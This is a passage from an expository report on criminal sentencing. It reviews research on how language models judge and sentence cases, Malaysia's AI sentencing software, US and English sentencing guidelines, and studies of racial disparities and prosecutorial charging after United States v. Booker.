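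Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all have learned the same habits. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) studied a related task, in which three models and three people graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with each other more than the people did on how comprehensive the reasoning was, with agreement scores of 0.41 and 0.09. Yet each model's grades correlated only weakly with the people's consensus.

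People's disagreement may also be informative. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers varied much less than the people's, even where the typical answers were similar. If 123 judges can't agree on a sentence, a defendant might want to know that, but an assistant that answers "seven years" every time makes the question look settled.

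### Following the law and choosing a sentence

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have run two experiments on how closely models follow legal rules. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had done with 31 US federal judges. It used a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, with four versions that varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision fit precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had done in the earlier experiment. According to Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy*, the students followed precedent 85 per cent of the time and the model did so over 90 per cent of the time. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, with little success.

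Their next experiment, published in 2026, used GPT-5 and a drier question, which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Posner described the results in a lecture that April. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. This was true both for firm rules and for looser standards that leave a judge more discretion.

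This is good evidence that a current model could check the legal limits on a punishment. It could probably spot a sentence above the statutory maximum, or a five-day suspension under a school code that allows three. The evidence that it would choose well within those limits is much weaker. The law largely determines the answer to a question about precedent or jurisdiction, but when a statute allows three months to five years for theft, a model can recommend any sentence in that range and still follow the law.

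Sympathy also matters differently at sentencing. An appeal judge should ignore a defendant's good character because it has no bearing on whether the lower court followed precedent. A sentencing judge often has to consider remorse, youth or a terrible childhood, so a model that disregarded them would be making a legal mistake. Sympathy didn't affect GPT-4o's decisions on appeal, but that doesn't show that models ignore irrelevant facts when they sentence. The models in JudiFair also had instructions to apply the law, and the defendant's wealth still affected the output of most of them.

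Posner doesn't think strict rule-following makes a good judge, and asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also pointed out that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. This matters for any scheme that relies on written reasons to keep discretion in check, because a model can argue persuasively for a 14-month sentence without revealing that it would have given a woman 10 months in the same case.

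### The order of the evidence and sympathy for the victim

The order in which a model reads evidence can affect its judgement. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) simplified each of six real Polish criminal cases into a charge, a passage suggesting guilt and a passage suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read the two passages in one order or the other and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. In half the conditions, they also gave a rating after the first passage. The researchers ran 720 trials for each model and type of prompt.

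The order of the evidence and the request for an early rating both clearly affected GPT-4o's final ratings. GPT-5.2 showed weaker versions of these effects, which suggests that newer models may be improving. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful thought or a duty to give reasons didn't reliably remove these effects. In the original version of the experiment, Polish judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, along with people who had no legal training, also gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last.

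The experiment was about guilt, so it doesn't show how many months the order of information in a file could add to a sentence. But if one probation officer starts a report with the offence and ends with the offender's new job, and another does the reverse, the same model could respond differently to the same facts, and nobody reading either report would know.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested whether language models share people's tendency to think better of someone merely because that person has been a victim. In one story, a student called Lucia lends a classmate her iPad. The classmate either returns it or breaks it, and the model rates Lucia's moral character on a nine-point scale. Lucia behaves identically in both versions, so her rating shouldn't change. Across five models, it was 0.5 to 1.9 points higher when the classmate broke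 the iPad, compared with 0.5 points among people in an earlier study. This effect might lead a model to recommend a harsher punishment for the offender, but Liu measured only how the models rated the victim.

Another of Liu's tests did ask models to sentence someone, either a doctor or a receptionist, who had stolen from patients. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more than the receptionist. For three other models the gap was less than four months, and the doctor did not always get the longer sentence. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer. The extra year may not have been bias, since a court might reasonably punish a doctor more for abusing patients' trust.

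Each prompt got only about ten valid answers, so small differences in Liu's results mean little. More worryingly, when models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10, individual ratings ranged from 3 to 9. The consistency that the Haifa studies found evidently doesn't extend to every model and question.

### Recommended sentences in Malaysian courts

Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak have used software that recommends sentences since February 2020. *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (The Star, 2020) reports that it initially covered two offences, drug possession and rape. The judiciary developed it with Sarawak Information Systems, a technology company. *Sabah Court Passed Four Sentences With AI Assistance* (Chee, 2020) reports that the recommendations drew on the courts' records from 2014 to 2019 and were meant to make sentences more alike.

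Blavatnik School of Government's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) describes the version of the system that courts in Peninsular Malaysia began to introduce in 2021, which is not an assistant like ChatGPT. The judge enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and, in drug cases, the quantity of the drug. The software compares these details with past cases from Sabah and Sarawak and gives a range of sentences. JudiFair treated nationality and occupation as irrelevant in most cases. If past judges were harsher on foreigners or the unemployed, the software could easily recommend harsher sentences for them too. Using these Borneo records in Peninsular Malaysia also assumes that the two regions should sentence alike.

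Malaysia calls the recommendations non-binding, and judges have treated them in different ways:

- In the first case, in February 2020, a 26-year-old unemployed man pleaded guilty to a drug charge. A screen in the courtroom displayed the recommendation of nine months in jail, and the magistrate imposed it (The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* has an account of the hearing).
- In *Denis v Public Prosecutor*, also in 2020, the system suggested 10 months for possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The magistrate gave 12 months to deter others, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why.
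- In a 2021 assault case in Kuala Lumpur, the system proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit, and the court imposed 1,800.
- In 2025 the High Court at Sandakan upheld a recommended sentence of 10 months for 0.07 grams of methamphetamine. The offender had argued that it was excessive, but the court found that the magistrate had considered everything relevant.

The system recommended 10 months in both the 2020 and 2025 drug cases, although one involved seven times as much of the drug. The offenders' records might explain this, or the system might give little weight to differences between such small amounts. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right. A handful of reported cases also can't show whether sentences have become more alike across the country, and no published study seems to show this either.

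In Chandran's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*, Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer whose client was sentenced with the software's help, said in 2022 that he thought its use was unconstitutional because the Criminal Procedure Code didn't provide for it. By July 2026, courts in several states had used AI sentencing tools, but Malaysia still had no specific rules on AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for the judges who use it. The government was consulting on a general AI bill, but its published plans didn't cover criminal procedure.

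## How sentencing guidelines limit a judge's choice

The Malaysian software gives magistrates a range of sentences based on what earlier judges did. Sentencing guidelines also give judges a range, but a public body sets it in advance and publishes the factors behind it. Minnesota adopted guidelines in 1980, and the US federal courts followed in 1987. The federal guidelines made different judges' sentences somewhat more alike. It is less clear whether guidelines reduced racial gaps, and some contain rules that widen those gaps even when every judge applies them the same way.

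### Reading a sentencing grid

The federal grid has 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the defendant's criminal history, which makes 258 cells. Courts sentenced 61,678 defendants under the federal guidelines in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*. A judge works through the grid in four steps:

1. Find the offence level, from 1 to 43. Each crime has a starting level, and facts such as the amount stolen or the use of a weapon can change it.
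2. Add up points for the defendant's earlier sentences, which give a criminal history category from I to VI.
3. Find the cell where the row and column meet. It contains a range in months.
4. Choose a sentence inside or outside that range and give reasons. Either side can appeal.

Suppose Ana and Ben each commit the same offence at level 20. Ana has no record. Ben has several recent convictions, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 4* (2025) gives the rules for counting them:

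| Ben's record | Points |
|---|---|
| Three separate prison sentences for theft, each longer than 13 months | 9 |
| Six months in jail for another theft | 2 |
| Probation for possessing drugs | 1 |
| Committing the new offence while on that probation | 1 |
| Total | 13 |

The last point is added only for people who already have at least seven. With 13 points, Ben is in category VI. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) gives him a range of 70 to 87 months and Ana a range of 33 to 41. The shortest sentence in Ben's range is 29 months longer than the longest in hers.

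The ranges are narrow because Congress limited their width. The top of a range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25 per cent or six months, whichever is greater (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *2025 Basics*, 2025). A judge who stays within Ben's range can therefore vary the sentence by up to 17 months, which is less than the 37 months that Ben's record has already added to the bottom of the range. Amendments that the Commission approved in April 2026, effective 1 November, keep the existing table and clarify when a judge can choose probation or a fine instead of prison (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *2026 Amendments in Brief*, 2026).

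### Binding, presumptive and advisory guidelines

Two identical grids can limit judges very differently, depending on what a judge has to do to reject the range.

| System | Status of the guidelines | When a judge may go outside them |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, 1987 to 2005 | Binding | Only in unusual circumstances that the guidelines did not adequately cover |
| Minnesota | Presumptive | When there are "substantial and compelling" reasons, which a higher court can review |
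| England and Wales | Presumptive in effect | When following them would be contrary to the interests of justice |
| US federal courts since 2005 | Advisory | When the broader factors in federal law justify another sentence |

Minnesota's grid gives a presumptive sentence and a range around it. The Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Grid* (2026) sets a presumptive sentence of 306 months for intentional second-degree murder by someone with no record. A judge can give anything from 261 to 367 months, and a sentence outside that range is called a departure.

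Judges can weaken a presumption over time. *Report to the Minnesota Legislature reveals a troubling lack of judicial adherence*, an article from the conservative think tank American Experiment, uses the state's figures. The gap between the prison sentences that the guidelines called for and those that judges imposed grew from 0.1 per cent in 1982 to 14.6 per cent in 2023. American Experiment blames judges for being too lenient, but the figures are also consistent with judges having good reasons to keep people out of prison.

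In England and Wales, the Sentencing Council, an independent public body, writes a separate guideline for each common offence instead of a single grid. The court assesses the harm and the offender's culpability, takes a starting point from the guideline and adjusts it for matters such as earlier convictions. The court's duty to follow the guideline mainly concerns the range of sentences for the offence as a whole, which can be wide.

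The federal guidelines became advisory when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005. For the next two decades, judges first calculated the range, then considered whether to depart from it for a reason in the Guidelines Manual, and then considered broader factors that Congress had listed, including the defendant's history and character. A sentence outside the range for one of those broader reasons is called a variance.

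In November 2025 the Commission removed the second step. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that judges had already largely abandoned it. Part of the reason was the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Irizarry v. United States* that judges don't have to warn the parties before a variance, although they had to before a departure. The Commission kept a provision for defendants who help prosecutors but changed its form. According to the National Law Review's *Sentencing Guidelines* (2025), variances already accounted for the vast majority of sentences outside the range, and the Commission doesn't expect the change to affect outcomes.

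A federal judge can reject the guideline range fairly freely, but must still calculate it first and explain the final sentence. An AI assistant's recommendation would also be advisory, but unless a court adopted similar rules, a judge could accept or ignore it without explaining why.

### Differences between judges

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999), the best-known test of the federal guidelines, compared the average prison sentences of judges who had comparable caseloads. If one judge's average is much higher than a colleague's and their cases were similar, the difference is probably due to the judge.

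In 1986–87, before the guidelines, the expected difference in sentence length between two typical judges was about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93 it was about 11 per cent, or 3.9 months. This is a real improvement, but the percentage fell more sharply than the gap in months because the average sentence had risen from about 29 months to about 35.

*Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) also found that differences between judges in their general harshness or leniency had shrunk. Neither result shows how much of the decline the guidelines caused, because Congress passed new mandatory minimum sentences in the same period, which also limited judges.

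Averages can also hide disagreement between judges. A judge who is harsh on drug dealers and easy on fraudsters may have the same average sentence as one who does the opposite, even though a drug dealer would get a harsher sentence from the first judge.

### Racial gaps in Minnesota and Ohio

Judges can give more similar sentences and still share a bias, so researchers also compared how groups of defendants fared before and after a state adopted guidelines. When Wooldredge, Griffin and Rauschenberg published *(Un)anticipated Effects of Sentencing Reform on the Disparate Treatment of Defendants* in 2005, they knew of only two independent studies of this kind, both from Minnesota. Moore and Miethe found in 1986 that the offence and criminal record had become stronger predictors of the sentence, while race, sex, employment and education no longer had a significant effect. Stolzenberg and D'Alessio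 followed the courts for longer and reported in 1994 that the early improvement had gradually reversed.

Ohio's guidelines took effect on 1 July 1996 and left judges more choice than Minnesota's. Wooldredge and his colleagues compared 5,573 people indicted for felonies in 24 counties, about half in the year before the reform and the rest in 1997. They adjusted for the seriousness of the offence, earlier prison terms, employment and other differences between defendants.

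| Outcome | Before the guidelines | After the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the conviction | More serious for Black defendants | No significant racial difference |
| Chance of prison after conviction | No significant racial difference | 61 per cent for Black defendants, 53 per cent for white defendants |
| Length of the prison term | About two months shorter for Black defendants | No significant change |

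Critics of guidelines had predicted that limiting judges' discretion would give prosecutors more influence, through the charges they brought and the deals they offered, and that any bias would shift to those decisions. The Ohio results don't fit the simplest version of this prediction. The racial gap closed in convictions, where prosecutors have most influence, but one opened in imprisonment, which is formally the judge's decision.

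But prosecutors may have influenced that decision too. Plea bargains lowered a convicted defendant's chance of going to prison after the reform, but had made no significant difference before it. Black defendants who plea-bargained after the reform were also more likely than white defendants to end up with more serious convictions.

The evidence on how prosecutors adapted is somewhat mixed. Wooldredge and Griffin (2005), in *Displaced Discretion Under Ohio Sentencing Guidelines*, found a significant but modest rise in charge reductions after the reform, and no other sign that prosecutors' choices had created substantial disparities. In their study with Rauschenberg, however, convictions for some serious felonies matched the original charges more closely than before, and the researchers suspected that plea deals had come to focus more on the sentence than on the charge. Both studies used cases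 from 24 Ohio counties, so they are hardly independent.

Later studies of Ohio were more favourable. Wooldredge, Griffin and colleagues (2011), in *Victim-Based Effects on Racially Disparate Sentencing in Ohio*, found that before the guidelines, but not after, Black men accused of victimising white people were less likely than other defendants to get a plea bargain. *Short Versus Long Term Effects*, a study of one of the state's largest courts in 1995, 1997 and 2005, found that reductions in many disparities had lasted, unlike those in Minnesota.

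These studies compare a state with its own past, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024), a US think tank, made a broader comparison of 12 states between 2010 and 2020 and found that changes in sentencing law were generally not associated with changes in racial disparity in imprisonment. The laws were of many kinds, though, and few resembled the adoption of a grid.

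### Disparity in the rules themselves

A judge who applies a rule evenly can still produce a racial gap if the rule affects one group more than another. Federal cocaine sentencing in the United States is a clear example. In 1986 Congress set a five-year minimum sentence for dealing 5 grams of crack cocaine or 500 grams of powder cocaine, a ratio of 100 to 1, and the federal guidelines used the same ratio in their offence levels. Most people sentenced in federal court for crack offences were Black. Dealers make crack from powder cocaine, and the two contain the same drug, but supporters of the ratio argued that crack was more addictive and caused more violence. In 2010 Congress raised the crack threshold to 28 grams, which cut the ratio to about 18 to 1.

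A paired test wouldn't detect this disparity, because a judge or an AI assistant could give a Black and a white defendant the same sentence for the same crack offence. The disparity appears only when someone compares crack cases with powder cases and asks whether the difference in punishment makes sense.

Criminal history points can have a similar effect. Ben got one point for a drug conviction that put him on probation and another for committing his new offence during that probation. If he had carried the same drugs in a neighbourhood where police seldom searched anyone, he would probably have 11 points instead of 13. That would put him in category V, where the range is 63 to 78 months and the minimum is seven months lower. If police search Black neighbourhoods more often, people who live there will get more points for the same conduct.

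The Commission's rules exclude some of the convictions most likely to reflect policing. Loitering, vagrancy and public intoxication never count. Trespassing, disorderly conduct and failing to obey an officer count only if the sentence was fairly heavy or the old offence resembles the new one. Neither exclusion covers drug possession.

There are still serious arguments for counting a person's record. The Commission argues that repeat offenders are more culpable than first offenders, that society should deter repeat offending, that the public needs protection from people likely to reoffend, and that repeated crime suggests rehabilitation is unlikely to work. It also says that its point system fits research on who reoffends. Most people would probably think it unfair if Ana and Ben got the same sentence. Congress took a similar view when it told the Commission to avoid unwarranted disparities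 between defendants "with similar records", which leaves room for different sentences when records differ.

The argument from culpability works best for Ben's four thefts. It works less well for the drug conviction, because someone who did the same thing but never encountered the police is just as culpable and gets no points. Another weakness of the argument from prediction is that researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions. Heavier policing would increase those as well as the original record, so the record could seem to predict crime better than it does.

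Counting old convictions is the hardest to defend on either ground. The Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *MSGC Comprehensive Review Steering Committee Report* (2025) cites research that after 7 to 10 years without a crime, a person's risk of offending is similar to anyone else's. Minnesota changed how it calculates criminal history, effective August 2026. The federal rules still count a prison sentence of more than 13 months if a court imposed it within 15 years of the new offence.

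### The dispute over pre-sentence reports

In 2025, politicians and the Sentencing Council in England and Wales argued over what equal treatment requires before a judge chooses a sentence. The dispute was about pre-sentence reports, in which probation officers tell the court about an offender's background and risk. Under the Sentencing Act 2020, a court must obtain a report for an adult unless it considers one unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *Sentencing Council controversy introduction of a two tier regime*.

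The Council published a revised guideline in March, due to take effect on 1 April, that listed groups for whom a report would "normally be considered necessary". These included people from ethnic and religious minorities, women, and anyone facing a first prison sentence. Scottish Legal News' *England* describes the list and the Council's initial resistance to changing it. The guideline didn't give anyone in these groups a shorter sentence, and a report doesn't bind the judge, but a judge who knows more about an offender may well see an alternative to prison.

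Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor, asked the Council to remove the list. When she introduced a bill to block it, she told Parliament that people standing before a judge are equal whatever their skin colour or faith (Parallel Parliament, *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill*). Critics called the guideline "two-tier justice", also the title of a report by the think tank Policy Exchange, *Two Tier Justice*. The Council suspended the guideline after Mahmood threatened legislation (New Law Journal, *Furore over judges' guideline*, 2025), and Parliament passed the bill that June. Guidelines can no longer single out groups for pre-sentence reports because of personal characteristics such as race or religion, though a court can still order a report for any individual.

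By contrast, Working Chance, a charity that helps women with convictions find work, argues in *A step backward* that the Act will leave judges sentencing people without understanding their circumstances.

Both sides wanted equal treatment, but Mahmood meant that the same rule should apply to everyone, while the guideline's defenders meant that judges should understand every offender equally well, which might take more effort for offenders whose lives are least like the judges' own. Data could help with part of this disagreement, for example by showing whether courts skip reports more often for minority offenders and whether a report changes the sentence, but it couldn't establish which kind of equality matters more. Reports for everyone at risk of prison would satisfy both sides. The 2020 Act already comes close to requiring them, but probation officers would need time to write them.

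The Council also lost some of its independence because of the dispute. The Sentencing Act 2026, which became law in January 2026, requires the Council to get approval for new guidelines from both the Lord Chancellor and the Lady Chief Justice, the most senior judge in England and Wales. The government called this democratic oversight. The Institute for Government, another think tank, said it undermined the Council, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025*.

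## Whether guidelines reduced racial gaps or moved them to prosecutors

Sentencing guidelines limit the sentence a judge can give for a charge, but prosecutors choose the charge. Critics predicted that limiting judges would shift bias to prosecutors. The best opportunity to test this came in 2005, when the US Supreme Court made the federal guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Some researchers found that the gap between Black and white defendants then grew, while others found that it stayed the same or shrank. Much of the disagreement arose because they measured different things. There is fairly strong evidence that prosecutors' choices contribute to the gap, but it is much less clear that guidelines caused this.

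### How a gap can move to an earlier stage

Suppose two groups of 100 defendants have behaved in exactly the same way. The facts of each case could support a lighter charge, for which judges give 24 months, or a heavier one, for which they give 60. Prosecutors bring the heavier charge in 30 per cent of group A's cases and 45 per cent of group B's. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Lighter charge | Heavier charge | Average sentence |
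|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 people, 24 months each | 30 people, 60 months each | 34.8 months |
| Group B | 55 people, 24 months each | 45 people, 60 months each | 40.2 months |

Group B's average sentence is 5.4 months longer. But a researcher who compared only people convicted of the same charge would find no gap, because the judges give everyone 24 months for one charge and 60 for the other. Stricter guidelines for judges wouldn't reduce the 5.4-month difference. Neither would an AI assistant that recommended 24 and 60 months regardless of race, even though it would pass a paired test.

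Discretion is displaced when limits on one official move choices, and any bias in them, to a stage with fewer limits. Legal scholars often call this "hydraulic", because pressing on a fluid in one place pushes it somewhere else. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, point out that the federal guidelines gave prosecutors more power but not really more discretion, since prosecutors could already choose among a wide range of charges. A judge who thought a charge too heavy could once impose a short sentence, but under binding guidelines the charge largely determined the sentence.

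Prosecutors could therefore make more credible promises and threats in plea bargaining. Guilty pleas rose from 87 per cent of federal convictions in the early 1990s to 97 per cent by 2004. In a 1996 survey, about three-quarters of federal district judges and chief probation officers said that prosecutors had the most influence on the final sentence.

As a safeguard, the guidelines let judges base a sentence on what the defendant had actually done, even if the prosecutor hadn't charged all of it. But plea agreements usually contain an agreed version of the facts, and a judge may have no other good source of information. Only 8 per cent of judges in a 1996 survey said they looked behind these agreements "somewhat or very frequently".

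### *Booker* as a natural experiment

*Booker* was roughly a natural experiment, in which an outside event suddenly changes one thing and researchers compare what happened before and after. The case was about the right to a jury trial, because judges had been raising defendants' maximum sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court responded by making the guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom, for reasons unrelated to race.

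Judges used that freedom immediately. In the five appeal circuits that Starr and Rehavi studied, the share of sentences outside the guideline range jumped from about 30 to about 40 per cent, nearly all of them below the range. If the guidelines had been keeping judges from favouring white defendants, the racial gap should have started to widen.

As an experiment, though, *Booker* has serious flaws. It changed the law for all but the pettiest federal offences at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare. Prosecutors also had time to prepare, because six months earlier, in *Blakely v. Washington*, the Court had found the same constitutional fault in a state's sentencing system. Then in December 2007 the Court strengthened *Booker* in *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, which made it harder to overturn a sentence outside the range. If the gap was wider in 2009 than in 2004, the cause could be any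 of these decisions or something else, such as a change in the kinds of crime that came to federal court.

### Studies that found a wider gap

The most influential figures came from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines. Its *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2010) covered May 2003 to September 2009, and the Commission later extended the analysis to September 2011. The analysis used statistical regression to estimate how much sentences differed by race among cases that were alike on other recorded factors.

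| Period | How much longer Black men's sentences were than white men's |
|---|---|
| May 2003 to *Booker* | 5.5 per cent |
| *Booker* to *Gall* and *Kimbrough* | 15.2 per cent |
| *Gall* and *Kimbrough* to September 2011 | 19.5 per cent |

These figures seem to show that the gap more than tripled as judges gained freedom. In 2013 the Commission called for legislation that would have made the guidelines nearly as strict as before. Congress never passed it, as *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* recounts.

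The comparison can't show that *Booker* caused the increase. Suppose Black defendants got sentences 5 per cent longer for fraud and 20 per cent longer for robbery, both before and after the decision. If robberies became a larger share of cases, the average gap would grow even though judges sentenced as they had before. Starr and Rehavi, who give this example, add that a gap already growing before *Booker* would also look wider in the later periods.

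*Free at Last?* (Yang 2015) found a much smaller increase after *Booker*. Black defendants' sentences rose by two months relative to those of white defendants, about 4 per cent of the average sentence. An earlier version (Yang 2012) described this as nearly doubling the racial gap. Yang also matched defendants to their judges, using the courts' random assignment of cases, and found a larger gap among judges appointed after *Booker*. This suggests that judges appointed earlier had grown used to the guidelines and kept following them.

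Random assignment makes the comparison between judges fairly convincing, because new and experienced judges should get similar cases. It helps less with the comparison over time, since *Booker* applied to all of them. New judges may also differ from experienced ones in ways unrelated to the guidelines. Yang also found that prosecutors had responded to *Booker* by charging Black defendants with offences that carried binding mandatory minimums, so prosecutors may account for some of the two months.

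### What the "presumptive sentence" hides

To compare equally serious cases, the Commission compared defendants with the same presumptive sentence, the minimum of the range the guidelines recommended. But the presumptive sentence depends on the charge, the plea deal and the agreed facts, all of which prosecutors influence. If prosecutors treat one group more harshly at those stages, its members will have higher presumptive sentences, and the regression will treat them as if they had committed worse crimes. In the invented example, that would hide the entire 5.4 months.

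The Commission also controlled for whether the judge had gone above or below the range. That is a strange choice in a study of *Booker*, which mattered mainly because it let judges go outside the range. If judges gave white defendants more sentences below the range, this control would remove part of the bias from the estimate that was supposed to detect it.

Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012) made the same basic objection in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, saying that the Commission had treated results of the legal change as background facts. Justice Roundtable's *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018), an advocacy fact sheet, adds that the model leaves out the racial effects of the guidelines' own rules.

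A flawed measure can still show a trend if the flaw stays the same, but Starr and Rehavi argue that this flaw changed. Suppose that prosecutors in the invented example become fairer and bring the heavier charge in only 35 per cent of group B's cases, while judges start giving group B three extra months for either charge. Group B's average is now 39.6 months, so the total gap has fallen from 5.4 months to 4.8. But a researcher who held the charge constant would report that the gap had grown from zero to three months.

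Something similar seems to have happened in the federal courts. Starr and Rehavi linked records from four agencies, which let them follow cases from arrest to sentence. They then estimated the gap between Black and white men from 2003 to 2009 in three ways, always adjusting for criminal history:

| What they held constant | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest offence and other facts from before the charge | 12.7 months | 10.6 months |
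| Final offence level, mandatory minimum and broad type of crime | 3.2 months | 6.5 months |
| The same, plus whether the judge went outside the range | 0.9 months | 4.2 months |

The last two rows are close to the Commission's method and show statistically significant increases. The fall in the first row isn't significant, so the total gap didn't clearly change. Black defendants' offence levels fell by nearly one level relative to white defendants', or about five months in the average case. Earlier stages had evidently become fairer, while the judge's decision accounted for more of the gap than before. The Commission may have been right that judges' sentences diverged more, but wrong to infer that Black defendants were worse off overall.

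### Studies that found no increase

Fischman and Schanzenbach studied four legal changes over 20 years that affected judges' freedom to depart from the guidelines. Racial gaps were generally smaller in periods when judges had more freedom. In shorter periods around each legal change, the gap was usually either smaller or not significantly different when judges had more freedom. Judges may have used their discretion to offset harsh charges or rules that affected minority defendants most.

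The exception came after the Supreme Court's 2007 decisions, when the gap grew. Fischman and Schanzenbach attribute this mainly to mandatory minimums, which judges usually can't go below. After 2007 these minimums applied to minority defendants more often, so judges couldn't reduce their sentences as much as those of white defendants. The gap grew mainly among people with long records or gun offences, whose sentences the minimums were most likely to affect.

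That explanation is plausible, but judges might also treat race differently in gun cases for reasons unrelated to minimums. Starr and Rehavi also object that Fischman and Schanzenbach adjusted for the base offence level, the starting score for a crime, which often depends on the charge and on facts such as drug quantity. That method is better than the Commission's, but it still leaves out some of what prosecutors do.

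Starr and Rehavi tried to isolate the effect of *Booker* using regression discontinuity, which meant fitting curves to monthly trends before and after the decision and measuring any jump between them. They ran the analysis separately by date of charge, conviction and sentence to distinguish prosecutors' responses from judges'. They included only circuits whose appeal courts had kept the guidelines binding after *Blakely*.

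When they sorted cases by sentencing date, the gap fell by 4 to 15 months, depending on how they drew the curves. Only two of the four estimates were statistically significant. As a check, they tried 12 arbitrary dates on which nothing relevant had happened and found apparent breaks in sentence length at four. These results are weak evidence that *Booker* reduced the gap. The data are so noisy that the method could easily have missed an increase as small as the two months Yang found. It also can't detect effects that built up over several years, as judges got used to their freedom or new judges joined the courts.

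The clearest racial change was in charging. Among cases charged just after *Booker*, the Black-white gap in mandatory minimums grew by 6 to 11 percentage points, mostly because of a spike in the first few months. Prosecutors may have expected judges to become lenient and turned to mandatory minimums, the one tool that still bound judges. Yang found a similar response by prosecutors, although the two studies disagree about judges.

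### Who gets a mandatory minimum charge

Starr and Rehavi's findings on charging are stronger than those on *Booker* because they don't depend on a single date. The study covered male US citizens in cases from 2007 to 2009. Black men's sentences were about 50 per cent longer than white men's, but differences in arrest offence, criminal history and other recorded factors explained most of this, leaving a gap of about 10 per cent.

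Black men were also nearly twice as likely as comparable white men to face a charge with a mandatory minimum. When Starr and Rehavi adjusted for that charge, half of the remaining sentence gap disappeared. When they instead used the mandatory minimum recorded at sentencing, for which the data were more complete, the entire remaining gap disappeared. In the invented example, too, judges show no gap once the charge is the same.

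A gun law had a particularly large effect. It added at least five years to the sentence of anyone who carried a firearm in connection with certain crimes and, at the time, at least another 25 for a second count. Prosecutors could decide how to treat a gun in the boot of a car, or ignore it. Starr and Rehavi quote a former US Attorney's account of a junior prosecutor who wanted to drop a gun charge against a drug dealer. The dealer had grown up on a farm, the gun was a rifle, and the prosecutor thought of him as a "good ol' boy".

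One anecdote is weak evidence, and the twofold difference doesn't prove that prosecutors were biased, because the arrest record might omit something that made Black men's cases more serious. Starr and Rehavi tested several possibilities, including poverty and the defendant's role in a group, and none explained the difference well. They also found no unexplained racial gap in sentences among women, which any explanation based on race alone has to account for.

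Rhodes, Kling and colleagues (2015), in *Federal Sentencing Disparity*, a working paper for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, were less convinced because they thought the arrest codes were too broad to describe what people had done. They also cite research by Johnson on people arrested between 2003 and 2005, in which racial differences in prosecutors' decisions tended to favour Black defendants. Johnson looked at whether prosecutors declined a case or reduced the charge, and studying different decisions could explain the different results.

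None of this establishes that guidelines moved the bias to prosecutors, because the federal data begin long after 1987 and prosecutors may have been just as biased before the guidelines existed. Two state studies test this more directly. In Minnesota, Miethe compared charging before and after the guidelines and reported in 1987 that racial disparity hadn't changed significantly. In Ohio, Wooldredge and colleagues found that the racial gap shrank in charge bargaining and grew in sentencing, the opposite of what we'd expect if the bias had moved to prosecutors, but they didn't examine the initial charges. The federal evidence does show that prosecutors can produce a gap that limits on judges won't remove.

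### Drug quantities just over the line

A mandatory minimum for drug dealing depends on the weight of the drugs, and prosecutors have some control over that too. The weight includes everything the defendant was responsible for trafficking, which can be much more than the police seized. A prosecutor can add quantities described by an informant, or hold one member of a group responsible for what the whole group sold.

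If prosecutors use this power to trigger minimums, cases should cluster just above each threshold. Rhodes and colleagues checked six drugs and found no consistent racial pattern. Black defendants were 10 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be above the 500-gram threshold for powder cocaine, but more likely to be above the lower threshold for marijuana. There was no strong difference for crack. But most thresholds are round numbers, such as 500 grams (half a kilo), so cases may cluster there because dealers sell drugs in those amounts.

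Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, avoided this problem by studying a change in the law. In 2010 Congress raised the threshold for a ten-year minimum sentence in crack cases from 50 grams to 280, an unusual amount at which almost no cases had clustered before. Tuttle compared 50,273 cases from before and after the change. The share recorded at 280 to 290 grams rose from about 0.5 to 3.9 per cent among Black and Hispanic defendants, and from about 0.3 to 1.7 per cent among white defendants.

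Several further results point to prosecutors:

- Records of drug seizures showed no cluster at 280 grams, but prosecutors' own case files did.
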